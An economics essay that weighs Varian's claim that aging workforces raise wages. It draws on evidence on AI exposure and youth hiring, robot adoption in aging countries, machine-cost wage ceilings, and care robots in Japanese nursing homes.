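Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, looked for effects on American employment in records from ADP, a payroll company. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a large language model could do or speed up.

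Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. Even in the most exposed occupations it grew by 4%, so there is no sign of mass displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

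This gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, while departures fell in both exposed and less exposed jobs. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. In occupations where people use it mainly to assist their own work, employment is flat or rising, especially for older workers. This partly supports Varian's distinction between replacing workers and helping them.

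Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers fell 18 percentage points further in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms or adjust for interest rates and remote work, but adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves it to 9 points. Adjusting for all three factors reduces it to 8 points, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Exposed occupations had also begun to diverge before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

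French data show a similar pattern. In the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026), Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues compared hiring across occupations with different exposure to generative AI. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in the exposed occupations. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts also ended, and firms that use AI intensively have about the same total headcount as other firms.

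Statistics Canada reached a different conclusion in November 2026, finding little evidence that AI was behind the fall in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, November 2026). That suggests a general slump in hiring. In the American payroll data, by contrast, youth employment rose in less exposed jobs. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, the French Treasury, 2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine the total effect, because too little time has passed and firms still make only modest use of AI.

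The American gap is small relative to the whole labor market, even on the most pessimistic reading. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. A 21-point difference for that 57% amounts to at most 1.2% of all jobs in the sample (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21). If the whole country had lost the same proportion of jobs, the share of adults with jobs would be about 0.7 points lower. This is an upper limit, because some of the young people found less exposed jobs and the sample overrepresents exposed jobs. Yet the margin in Varian's comparison was also small. His demographic effect exceeded his robot-based estimate by only 0.94 points over a decade, while the gap among young workers opened in less than four years.

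The shortage of entry-level openings also undermines Varian's answer to the skills problem. He argued that people learn best on the job, where training is more relevant and they are more motivated. If firms give simple tasks to software and stop hiring beginners, fewer people will get that training, and experienced workers may become scarce for a reason unrelated to birth rates.

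## Do workers gain when machines fill a labor shortage?

At Stanford in 2019, Varian said it was no coincidence that countries with high dependency ratios were looking hardest at automation, as Snyder reported. Automating in response to a labor shortage is good for living standards but complicates his argument about wages. If a shortage of workers causes automation, the two shifts in his diagram aren't independent, and automation offsets some of what workers gain from being scarce.

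### Why aging countries buy more robots

*Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) provides the best evidence for this link. Acemoglu and Restrepo measured aging as the change in the ratio of people over 55 to people aged 21 to 55, from 1990 to the level forecast for 2025. They used a forecast because a robot lasts about 12 years, so a firm buying one in the 2010s had to consider the workforce of the 2020s. They compared aging with the growth in industrial robots in 60 countries between 1993 and 2014. The stock rose from 0.87 to 5.05 robots per 1,000 workers in the faster-aging half of the countries, and from 0.40 to 1.90 in the slower-aging half.

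An extra 10 percentage points of aging was associated with 1.6 more robots per 1,000 workers, over half the average increase. Aging alone explains about 35% of the variation between countries. In 2014 the United States had 8.4 robots per 1,000 industrial workers and Germany had 17.1, and Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the gap would be half as large if the two countries had aged alike. Because migrants might move to countries with thriving factories and keep their populations young, Acemoglu and Restrepo also used birth rates between 1950 and 1985 to predict aging, and the result was very similar. The comparison excludes Japan, one of Varian's main examples, because the definition used in its robot statistics changed in 2000.

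The study is about robots used in factories rather than in elder care. Manual production work takes strength and dexterity, and people under 56 do most of it. When that group shrinks relative to older workers, factory wages rise and buying machines to replace factory workers becomes worthwhile. Aging increased automation most in industries that relied on these workers and had easily automated tasks. It had no such effect on the use of computers or manual machine tools, which mostly help workers rather than replace them.

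### How induced automation limits the wage

Varian's diagram can include this response. Let c be the percentage by which employers' demand for labor falls, through induced automation (automation that firms adopt because workers are scarce or expensive), when the wage rises by 1%. The total fall in demand is then d plus c times the change in the wage, and solving for the wage gives:

change in wage = (s − d) / (a + b + c)

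In the earlier example, where supply fell by 3% and demand by 2%, the wage rose by 1%. If c is 1, the wage rises by only 0.5%. Induced automation makes the gain smaller but doesn't turn it into a loss.

Acemoglu and Restrepo reach the same conclusion in a much richer model, where aging still raises the wage of the scarce factory workers after firms have responded with machines. Older workers' pay falls because there are more of them, although automation then pushes it back up. But this result holds only for automation caused by a country's own aging. Once firms in fast-aging countries have developed the robots, firms elsewhere can buy them too, which can lower both wages and employment there. The United States, Varian's home country, has aged more slowly than the average OECD country, so its workers are closer to this second situation.

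The effect on wages also depends on how much the machine saves. A machine that costs $19.50 an hour and replaces a $20 worker removes a job but saves only 50 cents an hour. A $5 machine saves $15, so its productivity effect is larger. If that effect is strong enough, c is negative and automation adds to the wage gain. In *Automation, Before and After the Pandemic*, Acemoglu (2022) used the term "so-so automation" for machines that displace workers without raising productivity much. He called automation in response to aging a "lifesaver" for Germany, Japan and South Korea.

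Wages do worst when a machine can do the whole job. Suppose a machine can pack boxes as well as a person for $20 an hour, and warehouses can rent as many as they like at that price. They need 1,000 hours of packing, and packers now earn $18. As packers retire, warehouses bid for the rest until the wage reaches $20. At $21 they would rent machines instead. If only 500 hours of human packing are left, machines do the other 500 and the wage is still $20. It is still $20 when ten hours are left. More generally:

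highest wage = machine cost per hour × machine-hours that one hour of human work replaces

Employers won't pay a packer more than it would cost to have a machine do the same work. If that limit is $20 for a packer who works as fast as the machine, it is $40 for one who works twice as fast. If the machine's cost falls by 10% a year, the $20 limit drops to about $11.80 in five years, however many packers retire. Production holds up, as Varian hoped, but once wages reach the limit, a shortage of workers doesn't raise them further.

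The limit doesn't apply to work that machines can't do, which is why Varian's claim about tasks and jobs matters here. If machines can mow a lawn but not prune roses, a skilled pruner can still become expensive, and cheap mowing may even lead people to keep more gardens. Adopting machines also takes time and money, and their rents rise if manufacturers can't keep up with orders. Wages can therefore stay above the long-run limit for years, which may be long enough for someone close to retirement.

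In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modeled what could happen to wages as machines approach AGI, meaning AI that can perform every task people can. If there are always enough harder tasks that only people can do, wages may rise forever. If human work has a maximum difficulty and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can fall sooner if automation outpaces investment, because too many workers then compete for the remaining tasks. In a fully automated economy, low birth rates would do little to protect wages, since machines could replace the missing workers.

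### Does aging slow growth or speed it up?

Jimeno and Basso (2019), in *From Secular Stagnation to Robocalypse?*, argue that aging is bad for both growth and workers. In their model, research can create new products, which at first only people can make, or find ways for robots to make existing products. When the workforce grows more slowly, inventing products becomes less profitable and automating them more profitable, so money moves from invention to automation. But automation can't continue indefinitely without new products to automate, so growth in output per person ends up lower. The labor share (the part of national income paid to workers) also ends up lower.

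Pay can rise even when labor's share of income falls. If the share drops from 60% to 55% while output per worker rises by 20%, pay per worker rises by 10%. In Jimeno and Basso's model, though, workers get a smaller share of an income that also grows more slowly.

They tested the model with population projections for the United States and Europe. Later retirement and robots that do research each made up for only part of the lost growth. In their "robocalypse" scenario, robots become cheaper as automation spreads, and both the labor share and growth fall substantially. The gloomy result for growth depends on the assumption that people must make each new product at first. Without it, growth per person may rise while the labor share falls. The assumption seems reasonable for a new kind of car, but less so for new software.

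The historical record is more encouraging. *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) compared 107 countries by their birth rates in 1950, then measured how much GDP per working-age adult grew from 1970, when those babies were turning 20, to 2020. Workers move to prosperous places, so the size of today's workforce is partly a result of growth. The study used 1950 birth rates instead because few parents then were planning around the economy decades later.

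One fewer birth per 100 people was associated with about 26% higher GDP per working-age adult in 2020 (23 log points in the paper). That is a large difference in birth rates, but the United States and Mexico differed by even more in 1950, at 1.6 births per 100 people. Acemoglu and colleagues also compared 722 American commuting zones, where one fewer birth per 100 people in 1940 was associated with about 16% more wage growth between 1960 and 2020, after adjusting for age, sex, race and education. They found no clear effect on total GDP, which suggests that smaller workforces produced about as much as larger ones would have.

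They credit labor-saving technology. Countries with low birth rates had faster growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labor and capital can't explain. They also exported more high-tech goods and had a larger share of their patents in computing and communications. The results for automation patents point the same way but are imprecise.

Acemoglu and colleagues used deaths in the Second World War to separate the effect of a smaller population from that of an older one. Most military deaths were of young men, while civilian deaths were spread across all ages. Losing 1% of the population in military deaths was associated with about 9.5% higher GDP per person in 1985, while losing 1% in civilian deaths was associated with about 3.5% lower GDP per person. With only 31 countries, both estimates are imprecise, and the civilian effect could easily be zero. Acemoglu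 and colleagues conclude that firms automate because young workers are scarce, not because the population is small.

This is good evidence for Varian's side on living standards, but less comforting for the young. In the paper's own model, automation reduces what an extra young worker adds to output, and the gains go to owners of capital and to older, skilled workers. The average wage can rise even if young people's pay doesn't. (Autor received research support from a Google fellowship program, among other funders.)

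The economics blogger Noah Smith was not convinced, because the country result fades as the researchers adjust for education, urbanization and region. With all three adjustments, the 23 log points shrink to 4, with a standard error of 12, so the effect may be zero. If these adjustments account for most of the result, differences between countries that we can't measure may account for the rest. The objection is serious, although one version of the estimate does survive the adjustments. That version uses two 25-year periods and weights countries by population, so it depends heavily on a few very large countries.

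The American result is more robust, at 7 log points with a standard error of 2 after every adjustment. Smith suspects that it reflects talented people and knowledge industries gathering in cities like Boston and San Francisco after 1970, and that those cities happened to have low birth rates in 1940. Consistent with his suspicion, the paper's main estimate falls from 15 log points to 5 if every commuting zone counts equally, because the relationship is stronger in large zones.

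Smith also objects that failing to find an effect on total GDP doesn't show that there is none. The margin of error is about 25 log points in either direction. He adds that fewer people means fewer customers, which weakens the incentive to invest in machines. He also sees a contradiction with Acemoglu's earlier finding that robots lower wages. The contradiction is smaller if we distinguish robots that firms adopt because their own country is short of workers from those that spread for other reasons.

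Past declines in birth rates may be a poor guide to future ones. Smith quotes the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, who calculates that a population with 1.56 children per woman keeps roughly 40% of its size after a century, while one with 0.75 keeps about 3.5%. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that the coming declines, particularly in China, are outside the range of their evidence. MIT's summary of their paper adds that firms may respond differently in the age of AI.

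### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Varian's argument ought to work especially well in elder care, because aging increases the need for care while reducing the number of people who can provide it. Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and labor in the service sector*, studied about 860 Japanese nursing homes using 2017 data. The robots included lifting aids, devices that help residents walk or bathe, and sensors that detect falls. Well-run homes might both buy robots and keep their staff, so simply comparing homes with and without robots could mislead. The researchers therefore used differences in how early and how generously prefectures subsidized robots.

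Care homes in Japan that adopted robots employed 28% more care workers and 39% more nurses, according to Stanford's *How robots are easing Japan's elder care worker shortage* (2026). These homes also had less trouble keeping staff. All of the added jobs were nonregular, meaning flexible and often part-time.

These homes had plenty of work but too few people willing to do it. A lifting aid reduces the strain on a caregiver's back, so more people will take the job or stay in it. In Varian's diagram, that moves the supply curve to the right, which fills vacancies but tends to lower the wage. The evidence on pay is mixed. The abstract of an early version of the study, from the same January 2020 conference session as Varian's paper, is on the American Economic Association's page and reports some evidence of higher wages but no strong effect on staffing. A later version by Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka,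 also called *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, found that robots reduced the monthly wages of regular nurses, perhaps because the work had become lighter.

Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston surveyed homes again in 2020 and 2022. In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2024), they again found more staff and better retention, and caregivers spent more of their effort on tasks that need a human touch. Bed sores and the use of restraints declined as homes adopted robots, but homes with more mobility robots had more falls. In a summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they report that doubling the number of monitoring robots went with 3% more caregivers, or about 1.2 people per home. That looks much smaller than the earlier 28% figure, but the 28% compares homes with and without robots, so the two estimates aren't directly comparable. The 28% would also be too high if prefectures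 with generous subsidies helped their nursing homes in other ways.

### Which workers gain?

David Autor, a labor economist at MIT, gave the keynote at the 2019 Stanford forum and sat on the same panel as Varian. "It's a great time to be young and educated," he said, but he saw "no clear land of opportunity" for adults who hadn't been to college. Many of the new jobs open to them, such as making coffee or exercising horses, serve well-paid professionals in cities. Autor calls these jobs "wealth work". He made the point about college in his keynote, not in reply to Varian, but it exposes a gap in Varian's argument, because the average wage can rise while workers without a degree still have poor prospects.

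The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, argues that bargaining power matters more than technology. In Varian's diagram, employers compete for workers and have to pay the market wage. But changing jobs is hard. People have to search for openings, rearrange child care and perhaps switch health insurance, so an employer can pay somewhat less than the competitive wage without losing everyone. Workers may then get little of what new technology produces, even when it makes them more productive. The Institute notes that since the late 1970s, only the top tenth of earners have had their wages grow at close to the rate of productivity.

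The Institute's best example partly supports Varian. In the late 1990s the internet spread and productivity grew quickly, yet most workers' wages also rose at a healthy rate. The Institute attributes this to very low unemployment, the kind of tight labor market Varian expected from demographics. But it considers low unemployment a policy choice, and also wants stronger unions and a higher minimum wage. Acemoglu warned in 2022 that better labor market institutions can't be the whole solution, because higher wages cause more automation unless technology changes direction. With the $20 machine, for example, a union can win packers a raise from $18 to $20, but at $21 their employer would rent machines.

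The Institute was addressing public fears about AI, Korinek and Suh were studying full automation, and Jimeno and Basso were studying the general effects of aging and automation. They all answered the general claim rather than replying to Varian. Orszag and Blank challenged him in person at the Council on Foreign Relations.

### A shortage of caregivers and a surplus of office software

Varian's diagram has one labor market and one wage, but the workers whom aging makes scarce aren't necessarily those AI can replace. Aging countries are short of caregivers and manual production workers, while AI is strongest at office work. Suppose retirement reduces the supply of caregivers by 5% and AI reduces the demand for office workers by 5%. With the same slopes of 0.5 as before and no induced automation, caregivers' wages rise by 5% and office workers' wages fall by 5%. If the two groups are equally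 large and equally paid, the average wage doesn't change, but half the workers are worse off and the shortage of care remains.

There is also less reason to expect AI to protect office wages the way induced automation protects factory wages in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model. They found that aging had no effect on the adoption of computers. If AI resembles computers in this respect, it will spread through offices whether or not office workers are scarce, and in their model that kind of automation can reduce wages. The 2026 study complicates this a little, since countries with low birth rates produced a larger share of computing patents. But a patent shows where someone developed a technology, and firms anywhere can use that technology.

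Office workers who lose their jobs could move into care work, and some young people may go into it because occupations exposed to automation are hiring fewer of them. That would help older people who need care. But caregiving is physically and emotionally hard, and in Japan it pays less than many other service jobs that require little training. The newcomers would also ease the shortage of caregivers and so hold down the raises it should have brought.
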